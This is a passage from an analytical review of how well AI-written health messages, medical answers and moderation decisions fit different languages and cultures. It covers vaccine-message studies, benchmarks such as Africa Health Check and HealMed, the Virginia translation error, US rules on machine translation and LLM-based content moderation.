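A busy office may ask a second model to check the first one's work. Wang and colleagues describe a test in which human reviewers scored illustrations of corneal transplants. Drawings made by people received 97.1 per cent, while those from two AI systems received 29.2 and 37.5 per cent. ChatGPT-4o gave the AI images much higher scores than the human reviewers did. The errors in that test were anatomical, but a checking model could also miss a cultural error if it shares the drafting model's assumption about who makes decisions in a family.

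Having members of the audience review a message needn't cost much. For their ads, Simenec and colleagues worked with five Somali Americans: a research assistant, two undergraduates and two teenagers. One of the five checked the scripts ChatGPT had drafted, and the teenagers helped choose the characters' skin tone, voices and clothing. Each teenager received 50 dollars for about two hours' work, and the team finished four one-minute videos in two months. Hou and colleagues had six public health professionals and 20 parents try their chatbot for two weeks, then changed its roles and interface and added a list of common questions. Local involvement doesn't guarantee a good message, though, since many of the organisations behind the traditional campaigns in Nigeria and Kenya had a local presence too.

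### How audiences rated the messages

In the UAE study, 186 people rated 30 billboard messages, 15 by GPT-4 and 15 by humans, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human messages scored slightly higher for clarity (4.08 against 3.89). The quality scores were 4.12 and 4.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's messages were more consistent, while the human set often contained both the best and the worst messages.

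The humans had one advantage in the comparison, because three of the researchers wrote 15 messages each and picked the best 15 of the 45, while GPT-4 wrote only the 15 it was asked for. Hussain and colleagues suggest that idioms and local references made the human messages clearer, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test how well GPT-4 writes Arabic, because a native speaker translated all the messages. The raters were mostly women recruited through universities, and their average age was 22. Half were Emirati and the rest came from other Arab countries, whereas over 90 per cent of the UAE's population are immigrants, who speak many languages and follow many religions.

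The HPV study in China was smaller, with 60 students rating how persuasive each message was from 1 to 7. GPT-4's messages scored higher than the human-written ones on four of the 17 factors: side effects, misconceptions about vaccination, the example of admired groups, and conformity (pointing out that most people get vaccinated). The human-written messages scored higher on convenience, meaning the time, distance and procedure involved. The other 12 factors showed no significant difference. With 17 tests, about one is likely to look significant by chance, and the convenience result is the weakest of the five. At least three of GPT-4's four advantages would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

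On three of the four factors where GPT-4 won, all but side effects, students found the human messages no more persuasive than a set of baseline messages. Both GPT-4 and the human writers did worse than the baseline on three other factors, the ones that call for objectivity: scientific explanation, a source without official ties, and a balanced account of pros and cons. Xia and colleagues think readers trusted these messages less because they noticed the intent to persuade. Asking for a "persuasive" message may therefore have done more harm on these topics than any cultural misunderstanding.

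One of GPT-4's clearest wins came from messages telling Chinese students that everyone else is doing it. This conformity result also counts against a simple account of Western defaults, since an individualist model should be bad at writing such messages. However, the request had told the model to appeal to conformity, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 would choose that appeal unprompted.

To test tailoring, Simenec and colleagues randomly assigned 230 Somali American adolescents, aged 11 to 19, to watch one of four video ads for an online programme about nutrition and food advertising. Two ads used themes drawn from focus groups with Somali American teenagers, and two imitated the health ads that teenagers said they usually see. Viewers of the tailored ads found them more relevant, liked them more and were somewhat more willing to use the programme, although the last result was borderline.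 The researchers had also expected these viewers to write down more thoughts about the ad, as a sign of deeper engagement, but tailoring had no such effect. Adjusting the ads to viewers' ages made no difference.

AI tools helped make all four ads, so the trial compares tailored ads with typical ones, not AI with human writers. It may not isolate the effect of culture either. The typical ads deliberately used exaggerated, unrealistic language to resemble the usual health ads, while the tailored ads gave evidence for their claims. Teenagers from any background might prefer ads that give evidence. Tailoring increased willingness more among participants who identified strongly as Somali, which makes culture a more plausible cause. But the researchers ran that analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating.

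### A care appeal to parents who worry about purity

Misjudging an audience's values could do the most damage to a draft's moral appeal. Suppose the model writes a post that appeals to care, saying that measles can cause pneumonia and brain damage, that caring parents protect their children, and that readers should book a vaccination appointment today. One reader is a mother who thinks her son's body is clean and whole and that the injection would put something foreign into it. She agrees that caring parents protect their children, and she has refused the vaccine for that reason. More detail about measles won't answer her objection to the vaccine.

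A version that appeals to purity would present the virus as the contaminant. It would tell the mother that measles is a filthy disease and that the vaccine teaches her son's own body to keep it out. It would also tell her what the vaccine contains, which is what worries her. Both versions are medically sound and ask her to do the same thing.

The best-known evidence for this kind of mismatch comes from the United States. In *Association of moral values with vaccine hesitancy*, Amin, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2017) surveyed 1,007 parents using an older set of moral foundations that included liberty, meaning freedom from control by others. Parents who strongly endorsed purity had about twice the odds of being highly rather than slightly hesitant about vaccines (an odds ratio of 2.15, where 1 means no association). The odds ratio was similar for liberty, at 2.19, but only 1.06 for harm (the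 older name for care) and 1.00 for fairness. Traditional vaccine messages often emphasise harm and fairness.

Appeals to care may still work. The survey found that hesitant and accepting parents place similar value on care, so an appeal to it might move both groups a little. Amin and colleagues measured what parents believe but didn't show them any messages, so their results only suggest that purity appeals are worth trying.

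The results are even less certain outside the United States. One sample item for liberty was the statement that the government interferes far too much in our everyday lives. That complaint is familiar in American politics, but it might mean something else to a parent whose nearest clinic has closed. Purity scores are hard to compare between nations, and the purity label can cover different objections. An American parent may worry about impure ingredients, while objections to the HPV vaccine may be about sex. Hou and colleagues note that conservative sexual norms in China make sexual health hard to discuss openly.

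Studies elsewhere only partly match the American pattern. Pacific Standard's *The Complex Ethical Codes of Anti-Vaxxers* describes an Australian study that largely confirmed it. *Why we should care about moral foundations*, which covers Canada, the UK and the US, reports that purity predicted lower intentions to vaccinate in one study and liberty did in the next. A review, *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes*, adds harm to the moral concerns typical of people with anti-vaccination attitudes, since some of them fear that the vaccine will injure their child.

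The Dutch evidence casts the most doubt on using surveys to choose the right appeal. *Using moral foundations in government communication to reduce vaccine hesitancy* compared the moral language in government vaccination brochures from 2011 to 2019 with the national immunisation register. Uptake was higher when brochures used more language about authority and liberty, while purity language had at most a weak positive effect. Yet highly hesitant parents in the American survey cared less about authority than other parents did. The Dutch brochures may have worked mainly on parents who were never very hesitant, or the two countries may simply differ.

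*Moral foundations messaging to improve vaccine attitudes* (Winters, Christie and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Argentina that tested a purity appeal. Half of the 1,511 parents in the experiment saw a post from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, urging them to vaccinate their children against "disgusting diseases like polio and measles". Of those who saw it, 80 per cent scored high on a scale of trust in vaccines, compared with 73 per cent of those who didn't. The average rise was 0.33 points on a ten-point scale.

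However, parents in the control group saw no message, and the post also included a happy child and UNICEF's logo, so a care message with the same picture might have done as well. Only 111 of the parents had children who were behind on their vaccinations, too few to show whether the post worked on the group it was most important to reach. Winters and colleagues also warn that calling a disease disgusting can stigmatise people who have had it. An officer who used the purity version of the measles post would have to weigh that risk, particularly in a small district where people know which families have had measles.

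An LLM drafting a health message may favor appeals to care over appeals to purity. Zewail and colleagues found that GPT models underestimate how much most countries value purity, which probably makes them less likely to appeal to it. Their training text probably adds to this bias. Winters and colleagues cite an analysis of three million English-language Facebook posts in which care and fairness were the most common moral appeals and purity the rarest, although posts with purity language got more likes. A model that imitates human campaigners would inherit their preference for care even if it estimated everyone's values perfectly.

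### From ratings to vaccinations

None of the ratings above shows that anyone went without a vaccine because an AI message misjudged their culture, and very little research could show this. Members of a team that reviewed 54 studies of language AI for public health in African countries report in allAfrica's *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa* that only two showed measurable improvements. Even two is a generous count, because the team included better moods and stronger intentions to get vaccinated as improvements.

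The review found only one system in use with a measurable effect, a Facebook Messenger chatbot for people in Kenya and Nigeria who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. More than 22,000 people used it. Their intention and willingness to get vaccinated rose by 4 to 5 per cent, with the strongest effects among the most hesitant. The designers built the chatbot to address concerns that people had raised in focus groups in both countries. It was available only in English, which excluded people who weren't comfortable in the language, and it may have used prepared replies rather than an LLM. The trial supports asking people about their concerns before writing messages for them, but it didn't measure how many people got vaccinated.

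Local adaptation doesn't always work. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* describes how researchers adapted the content of COVID-19 chatbots for Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore and offered it in the main local languages. The Vaccine Confidence Project's *Evaluating the effectiveness of multilingual COVID-19 vaccine chatbots* reports mixed results that depended on the population.

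Hou and colleagues come closest to measuring whether an LLM changes health behaviour. They randomly assigned 180 school classes to get access to a GPT-4 chatbot about the HPV vaccine or to carry on with the usual local promotion. The chatbot drew its answers from a database of verified Chinese health information, including where to get vaccinated, and users could talk to an "expert" or a friendlier "nurse". After two weeks, 7.1 per cent of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 per cent of the 1,377 others. Most of these were bookings, which parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other. Families had to pay for the vaccine, and the version most wanted was scarce.

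Parents' willingness to vaccinate didn't improve compared with the control group, but 49 per cent of parents with the chatbot talked to a health professional about vaccination, compared with 18 per cent of those without it. The chatbot seems to have helped already willing parents find out how to go about vaccinating, and regular reminders to use it may have helped too. A message could therefore work without getting its audience's values right, if its values don't put people off and its practical information is correct. By the same reasoning, the false advice to see a family doctor may be the most harmful error in the measles post.

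A trial in three Western countries gave nearly the opposite result. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the UK to a three-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a government leaflet or no message. The chatbot was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Right after the conversation, the chatbot in its usual style had raised intentions to vaccinate about as much as the leaflet. It raised them less when it kept its replies short and chatty. By 45 days the chatbot's effect had disappeared, while the leaflet's was smaller but still present. Reported vaccinations didn't rise in any group.

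These are the countries whose values LLMs' defaults should fit best, yet the model did no better than a leaflet. So if an AI-written campaign in Nigeria fails to raise vaccination rates, cultural bias is only one possible explanation. Another is that a brief message of any kind may be too weak to change what people do. The two HPV trials also show that intentions can improve without behaviour improving, and vice versa, so ratings of persuasiveness are an unreliable substitute for measuring either.

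None of these trials both compared a default message with a culturally adapted one and counted vaccinations. Hou and colleagues counted vaccinations, but they compared an adapted chatbot with ordinary promotion. The trial by Simenec and colleagues compared tailored ads with typical ones and measured only intentions. Recruiting enough people need not be the obstacle. The Communication Initiative describes a trial in the Argentine province of Chaco that enrolled 249,705 people to compare a WhatsApp vaccination chatbot with one-way reminders.

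A trial that did both would also need to compare the AI post with what a health office would realistically do without it. An office with no writer might publish nothing, so a bland AI post that persuades a few parents would do some good. But the same post could leave people worse off if it replaced a campaign like the Igbo-language radio spots on malaria in Nigeria, which improved understanding among rural women. Amin and colleagues warn that some vaccine messages make hesitant parents more hesitant. A badly chosen appeal can therefore be worse than no message, whether a person or an AI writes it.

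## Medical accuracy when the language or cultural context changes

Health advice has to be medically correct, and the recipient has to be able to follow it. In the invented measles post, the advice to see a family doctor was medically sound but useless to parents in that district. Advice can also fit local habits but not work, such as a familiar herbal tea for a child with severe malaria who needs drugs within hours. A test that checks only medical facts will miss advice that people can't follow, and one that rewards local references may give credit to remedies that don't work.

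Whether people can follow medical advice depends on their practical circumstances as well as their customs. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes workshops with citizens and health professionals across Latin America. The researchers who ran them concluded that culture is tied to money, infrastructure, distance and local logistics, and that a health chatbot has to allow for families making decisions together. Telling a patient to come back on Thursday for a blood test is wrong if the patient lives a day's journey from the laboratory, even though it would be correct for someone nearby.

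### Africa Health Check

In *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether medical LLMs can recommend treatments that are sound and locally relevant. Their dataset has more than 130 country–remedy pairs, covering over 100 herbal remedies from ten African countries. One pair links bitter leaf to fever and malaria in Uganda. The researchers took the remedies from English-language medical papers published between 2020 and 2024, and kept those reported to have results and safety comparable to a standard drug's. They cite an estimate that roughly 80 per cent of Africans rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care.

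The five models tested are openly available LLMs with extra training on biomedical text. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Each multiple-choice question offered two herbs and two drugs, but only one of each suited the illness. In the paper's example, a 25-year-old man from Cameroon has malaria. The options are *Spilanthes oleracea* (the right herb), *Chamaerops humilis* (a palm that Moroccans use for digestive problems), the malaria drug chloroquine and the diabetes drug metformin. The correct answer is always the right herb.

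Each question has three versions. The full-context version describes the patient and asks which commonly used traditional herbal plant is most appropriate. The no-context version gives only the names of the four options and asks for the most appropriate one. The misleading version adds a false or irrelevant cultural note to each option, such as "popular in North African regions" after metformin.

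| Model | Right herb, no context (%) | Right herb, full context (%) | Wrong herb, full context (%) | Right herb, misleading notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 26.4 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 52.4 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 26.5 | 47.9 | 37.1 | 57.7 |
| UltraMedicalLLM-8B | 27.2 | 47.9 | 37.1 | 49.4 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 39.1 | 48.9 | 37.2 | 59.2 |
| UltraMedicalLLM-70B | 24.6 | 52.4 | 37.8 | 56.0 |

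The two 8B models have identical full-context results, down to the decimal, for all four options. This is probably a copying error, so at least one of those rows is unreliable.

UltraMedicalLLM-70B improved most when given the full context, from 24.6 to 52.4 per cent. Nimo and colleagues take such gains as a sign that cultural and medical details help models find the right remedy. But the full-context question also asks for a herbal plant, which rules out the two drugs among the answer options. A model that understood the question but knew nothing about African medicine would guess between the two herbs and be right half the time.

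We can separate the two effects by looking only at the cases in which a model chose a herb. Without context, all five models picked the right herb in 49 to 51 per cent of those cases, as expected when the question names no patient or illness and so has no right answer. With full context, UltraMedicalLLM-70B picked a herb 90.2 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of those picks were right. If only about half had been right, its score would still have risen to around 45 per cent. So about 21 of the 28 points it gained came from choosing a herb more often, and about 7 from choosing the right one more often.

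BioMistral-7B chose the right herb 49.5 per cent of the time and the wrong one 48.7 per cent, so it could tell from the question that the answer was a herb but not which one. This is the more worrying result for patients, because a chatbot with this weakness would respond to the word "traditional" by confidently recommending a locally plausible herb, and would be wrong about half the time.

Every model's score rose when the misleading notes were added, and OpenBioLLM-70B's rose most, from 48.9 to 59.2 per cent. Nimo and colleagues conclude that superficial cultural cues swayed it, but other changes to the prompt may be a simpler explanation. Besides the notes, the new prompt included a warning that they might be misleading and a second instruction to choose a traditional remedy. OpenBioLLM-70B's drug choices then fell from 13.9 to 2.2 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the increase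 in its score. The notes could hardly have helped the model find the right answer in the Cameroon example, where the note on the correct herb places that herb in rural Southeast Asia. To measure the notes' effect, researchers would have to add them without changing the instructions.

*Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to such a test. The researchers took medical questions and added cultural details that shouldn't change the clinical decision, and the models' accuracy fell. Information about a patient's background can therefore make a model's answers worse as well as better, so an operator who adds it to a prompt should check that the medical answers are still right.

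### The Cultural Bias Score

The multiple-choice results provide little evidence of a Western default. With no context, the three smaller models chose herbs and drugs about equally often, and OpenBioLLM-70B chose herbs 79 per cent of the time. The evidence for a default comes from a second task, in which the model fills a gap in a patient description with either a herb or a drug. The researchers assume that the two work equally well.

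The Cultural Bias Score is the share of items for which the model gives the drug at least as high a probability as the herb, so a score of 0.5 means an even split. Without examples or extra instructions (the "zero-shot" condition), BioMistral-7B scored about 0.73, and OpenBioLLM-8B and UltraMedicalLLM-8B both scored about 0.80. The researchers didn't run this task on the two 70B models.

Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered most scores by 0.05 to 0.20. Telling the model what role to play lowered BioMistral-7B's score to about 0.63 but left UltraMedicalLLM-8B's very high, so the same instruction can reduce bias in one model and increase it in another.

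A second measure, Cultural Bias Attribution, uses a method called integrated gradients to estimate how much each word of the prompt contributed to the probability of each candidate, compared with a prompt that has no cultural information. The measure is the share of items in which the prompt's words contributed at least as much to the drug as to the herb. Nimo and colleagues interpret a high value, combined with a moderate bias score, as a sign that good prompts can move a model towards local remedies. This seems inconsistent with their definition, under which a high value means that the prompt favoured the drug. They warn that integrated gradients can assign influence to the wrong words.

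A more basic limitation is that a high bias score may reflect the familiarity of drug names as much as a judgment about treatment. A model's probability for a word depends partly on how often the word appears in its training text, and medical papers mention chloroquine far more often than *Spilanthes oleracea*. That would still be a skew in the model and could affect what it writes, but the models didn't write any advice in this task. The score also doesn't account for the size of the difference, so a drug barely more probable than the herb counts the same as one a thousand times more probable.

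If the drug works better, a model should prefer it, so calling that preference a fault depends on the assumption that the two treatments are equally effective. The researchers say they kept only remedies without serious safety concerns, but their screening checklist did not require each paper to include safety data or a control group. They also concede that the two treatments may not be equivalent in every scenario. Both answers in the malaria example are doubtful. Cameroon stopped using chloroquine as its standard malaria drug in the early 2000s because the parasites had become resistant, so the "Western" answer is out of date there. A patient who took only the herb could miss the treatment that has replaced chloroquine.

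For these reasons, a lower bias score doesn't mean safer advice. Nimo and colleagues state that their measures don't cover factual correctness or harm to patients. To test safety, researchers would need clinicians from the country to judge complete answers, including whether the model told a patient with fever to get a malaria test, asked what else they were taking, and warned against delaying treatment. A good answer in Nigeria might mention bitter leaf because the patient probably knows it, and still send them to a clinic.

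The choice of models also limits the conclusions of Africa Health Check, because the results for its five models may not hold for the much larger general-purpose models that most people use. *AfriMed-QA* (2024), an earlier benchmark with about 15,000 questions on African health care, tested 30 models and found that small general models and specialised biomedical ones, including both sizes of OpenBioLLM, were especially prone to invent or omit information. The small models also struggled with questions about the most common diagnosis or the most likely next step, where the right answer depends on which diseases are common locally.

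Later benchmarks extend the approach to other traditions. *TreeProbe* (2026) tests whether LLMs can reason within the concepts of Tibetan medicine. A model that did well on it could explain what a Tibetan practitioner would recommend and why, which could help a doctor talk to a patient who uses both Tibetan and conventional medicine. A high score would not be evidence that the recommended treatment works.

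### The same question in another language

The language of a question can lower the accuracy of a model's health advice even when the correct answer is the same everywhere. Researchers measure this effect by asking a model the same questions in several languages. *Better to Ask in English* (2023) used three expert-annotated sets of health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and found pronounced differences in the quality of the answers. Companies have since replaced those models, and newer studies disagree about how much of the gap remains.

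*HealMed* (2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 14 models in nine languages on four sets of multiple-choice questions and two sets of tasks in which the model judges whether one medical statement follows from another. Average accuracy was lower in each of the eight other languages than in English. *HealMed* also compared accuracy in six languages with a lot of digital text, such as German and Japanese, with accuracy in three that have less (Thai, Swahili and Zulu). The gap was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points for the five proprietary models and 21.7 points for Qwen3-32B-thinking, the most accurate of the other models.

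That contrast matters most to organisations with little money. A clinic might choose an open model to run it on its own computers and keep patients' data there. If its patients speak Zulu, the clinic could give up far more accuracy than it would expect from an English-language ranking of models.

Several studies found no clear gap in accuracy between languages. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* tested GPT-4o on 4,917 case descriptions of rare genetic diseases in ten languages, including Turkish, Czech and Japanese, and it did about equally well in all of them. *Large Language Models in Patient Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, a pilot study, found no significant difference in accuracy between English and Chinese answers about heart disease from ChatGPT-4o, Gemini or DeepSeek R1.

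These results are compatible with *HealMed*'s. All the languages in the two studies have plenty of digital text, and the models were large. The rare-disease study also built its cases from standard medical terms and fixed templates in each language. A patient who describes symptoms in dialect, or with a word that covers both "stomach" and "liver", gives the model a harder task.

A real gap between languages can also fail to reach statistical significance when a study is small. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* tested models on the same clinical cases in English and Polish. GPT-5 gave the correct final diagnosis in 96.7 per cent of the English cases and 89.7 per cent of the Polish ones. In Polish, Qwen2.5 was 5 points worse and Llama 3.3 about 9 points worse. None of these differences was statistically significant, but percentages such as 96.7 (29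 out of 30) suggest that there were only about 30 cases, too few to detect gaps of this size reliably. On another measure, the number of plausible alternative diagnoses, GPT-5 did about equally well in both languages, while Qwen2.5 averaged 2.33 in English and 1.53 in Polish.

More training text and better reference material can narrow the gap. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) assembled more than 800,000 medical training and test items in 20 languages, seven of them low-resource. Models trained on this material scored nearly 40 per cent higher on average than the original versions, and their scores more than tripled in some low-resource languages. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) let models look up information before answering. For Basque and Kazakh, searching in both English and the patient's language worked best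 and brought accuracy to about the level of the high-resource languages. Searching only PubMed, the main database of medical papers, was less useful because it contains little in languages other than English.

### Language skill and local knowledge

A medical exam question translated into another language tests how well the model understands that language, but the correct answer still assumes the drugs, equipment and guidelines of the country where the question was written. A model could score equally well on an American exam in English and in Zulu, yet give South African patients advice that their clinics can't carry out.

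*Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models* tested whether language was the main obstacle for Western models by giving four models 562 questions from a Chinese radiation oncology exam, first in Chinese and then in a professional English translation. If it were, the Western models should have improved in English, but GPT only rose from 75.1 to 76.2 per cent and Gemini stayed at about 82. The Chinese models lost a few points in English (DeepSeek fell from 85.2 to 80.8 per cent), but as a group they still did better than the Western ones.

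GPT's low score is therefore not mainly due to trouble reading Chinese. The researchers attribute the difference to local knowledge, such as which treatments Chinese guidelines recommend. Gemini's result complicates that explanation, because it did slightly better than DeepSeek in English. The four models differ in general ability as well as in origin, and an exam from a second country would help separate the effects of the two.

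*Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use* rated answers about autism from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for people in the United States, England and Türkiye. Average accuracy was between 3.63 and 3.97 on a four-point scale in all three countries, and ChatGPT's average was almost the same in each. Within Türkiye, accuracy depended on the model and on whether the question was in Turkish or English. The high scores suggest that the facts were mostly right, but an accurate answer can still omit local information a parent needs, such as which service assesses children and how long the wait is.

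Researchers increasingly score the quality, readability and safety of medical answers separately. A correct answer written for specialists would pass an accuracy test but still confuse the patient. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares English and Chinese answers from six flagship models, including ChatGPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Fable-5, to questions from patients whose hip bone is dying for lack of blood. It treats each of the three qualities as something that could vary with the language.

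*Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* cites evidence that LLMs answer about 80 per cent of yes-or-no health questions correctly, compared with 50 to 70 per cent for conventional search engines. A model that is 5 points less accurate in someone's own language than in English could therefore still be better than their other sources, though it would leave them worse off than an English speaker with the same illness.

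### The Virginia vaccine page

The best-documented public case of a language error in an automated health message dates from early 2021, before today's chatbots. The English version of a COVID-19 page on the Virginia Department of Health's website said "the vaccine is not required", which Google Translate translated into Spanish as "la vacuna no es necesaria". WAVY's *Translation on Virginia Department of Health's website told Spanish readers* explains that this can mean the vaccine isn't needed at all, although health experts strongly recommended it. At the time, Latinos in Virginia were catching the disease at alarming rates.

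The department's communications director defended the translation, saying that many Spanish speakers read the sentence as intended, to mean that nobody would force the vaccine on them. She had a point, because "necesaria" can mean either "required" or "needed", but "obligatoria" would have ruled out the second meaning. Each word was a defensible translation, but the sentence as a whole could mislead readers who had opened the page to decide whether to get vaccinated.

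A Spanish translation on a Virginia website said the vaccine was "not necessary", and a member of the state's vaccination advisory group raised the alarm (KFF Health News, *Spanish Translation On Virginia Website Says Vaccine ‘Not Necessary’*). By then the sentence had been online for nearly a month (Graham, *Carroll Foy announces proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community*). *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap* (MultiLingual) traces the error to the health department's procedures. For critical COVID-19 information, the department relied mainly on Google Translate and three marketing agencies that didn't list translation among their services, although Google cautions medical providers against using the free tool for medical translation. The following month, a journalist whose first language is Spanish found that the state's new vaccine registration site also used Google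 Translate (Graham, *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19 page again*).

The case is clear evidence that a wrong translation appeared on a real page at a time when it mattered. The evidence of harm is weaker, because nobody counted how many readers misunderstood the sentence or skipped a vaccination because of it. The error was also one of language rather than misjudged values, and it came from a translation tool, not a chatbot. A current LLM might well choose "obligatoria", especially if the prompt explained what the page was for. But publishing the Spanish without having a qualified person read it first, as the department did, would be just as risky with a newer tool.

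Virginia has since built up its language services. The Virginia Department of Health's *Language Access Resource Guide* (2025) directs staff to a translation manager, a library of translated documents and outside vendors, and lists 12 priority languages, including Spanish, Amharic and Russian. However, according to its *Language Translation Disclaimer*, the department still uses Google Translate for its web content and accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of the translations.

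### The US rule on machine translation

About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). Federal law gives them some protection against errors like Virginia's. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under that section deals with machine translation directly. Its text, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

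- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

In *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, the lawyer Christina Nguyen (2026) points out that many health care documents are likely to meet at least one of these conditions. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) doesn't require review of every machine translation, and it doesn't require providers to tell patients that a machine translated the text. In a December 2024 letter, HHS also allowed providers to use an unreviewed translation in an emergency if a translator checks it as soon as practicable. Providers should then warn patients that the document may contain errors. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* notes that bilingual employees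 don't qualify as reviewers just by saying they are proficient.

HHS justified the requirement with a review of research in which every study found error rates too high for use in health settings, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*. That research is now at least two years old, and the *HealMed* results suggest that the best current models handle medical text in many languages well. The case for review now rests on how hard the remaining errors are to spot in an office where nobody reads the language.

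The translation rule is still in force, although other parts of US anti-discrimination law have changed. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the 2024 regulation's provisions on gender identity, but the official notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice has unequal effects without any intent to discriminate, which describes most translation errors. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that this change applies only to Title VI. The duty to have translations reviewed therefore remains, but HHS has lost one way to act against a provider whose language services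 work badly for one group.

Some states have added their own rules. Nguyen describes a California law that requires a disclaimer on AI-generated health communications if no human has reviewed them, and a Texas law that requires providers to disclose the use of AI in health services or treatment. A California bill pending as of May 2026 would exclude unreviewed AI output from the legal definition of a translation.

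If the federal rule had existed in 2021, it would probably have required Virginia to have its vaccine page reviewed. The rule fits LLMs less well because HHS defines machine translation as automated translation between languages. That clearly covers a Spanish version of an English post, but a health officer can now use a model to write the post in Spanish from the start, which leaves no source text and arguably no translation to review. Even where the rule applies, the translator's job is to check that the two versions match, so an accurate Spanish translation of "ask your family doctor" would pass even if the reader doesn't have one.

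## How automated moderation judges a post and where culture enters

A health office can have someone read each of its few posts before publishing them, but a platform has to judge posts that strangers have already written, and there are far too many for people to read. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) notes that Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, processed 500 million requests a day in 2021. In the invented case of the teenager's greeting, a classifier of this kind judged the post, but people had made several choices before the post reached it.

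### From a written policy to a decision

The platform first writes a policy, such as a ban on demeaning people because of their race. The policy is too general to apply directly, so staff turn it into guidelines with definitions and borderline examples. Paid annotators follow the guidelines to label thousands of posts as violating or acceptable. Engineers then train a classifier on the labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) calls this the traditional pipeline.

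A moderation policy already reflects its writers' idea of what demeans people. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that definitions of hate speech differ between legal, cultural and institutional settings, and that these differences carry over into datasets. Classifiers often do much worse on datasets they weren't trained on, partly because the annotators of those datasets followed a different definition.

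The classifier gives each new post a score, say 0.83 for the greeting, and the platform acts on posts that score above a threshold. It would act on the greeting if the threshold were 0.8, but not if it were 0.9. Lowering the threshold catches more hate but also more acceptable posts. The platform can remove a post, add a warning, block it in some countries or stop recommending it.

A human moderator may decide every flagged case, using the score as a guide, or review only the posts close to the threshold. Some sites can't afford moderators and let the software act alone, which Jigsaw discourages. Human review doesn't remove the cultural problem. Chan, Redondo García and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Content Moderation with Culturally-Aware Models* (2023) that a moderator's norms may not match those of the place a post comes from. A reviewer in another country who knows the teenager's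 word only as a slur would probably confirm the removal.

An appeal is the teenager's first chance to explain what the word means in their town. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) lists appeals and deliberation among the human processes that moderation still needs when an LLM applies the rules. But appealing a removal can only restore a post that was wrongly taken down. If the system misses a threat, someone has to report it, and the report may go to the same classifier or reviewer.

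### When an LLM applies the policy

To moderate with an LLM, a platform puts its policy and the post into a prompt and asks whether the post breaks the rules, so it doesn't need a training set for each policy. Staff can change the policy by editing the prompt, whereas a classifier would need new labels and retraining. An LLM can also weigh context that a simple classifier ignores, such as the friend's cheerful reply to the greeting, if the platform supplies it.

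Cultural assumptions then enter through interpretation. A policy against "demeaning" language doesn't specify whether a particular word demeans anyone when friends use it, so the model's answer depends on its training text and tuning. Palla and colleagues explain why such gaps matter more than they did when moderation relied on large labelled datasets. Thousands of other examples in a dataset can outweigh an annotator's mistake, but an ambiguous sentence in a prompt affects every decision that relies on it. They also review research showing that switching a prompt from paragraphs to bullet points, or changing its capital letters, can alter an LLM's output.

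Platforms usually still use human labels to check whether an LLM applies the policy as intended. They compare the LLM's decisions with the labels, so if the labelers all come from one country, the LLM will look accurate when it agrees with them.

### Who finds a comment offensive

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 items, mostly English-language social media comments, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The dataset has 4,554 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each one. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, while the others used their own. All participants also completed the MFQ-2, a questionnaire on six moral foundations.

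*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same participants, reports that average offensiveness ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the group of East and Southeast Asian countries that includes China (both 0.80). The difference was statistically significant for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Giving participants a definition of offensiveness narrowed the differences but didn't remove them.

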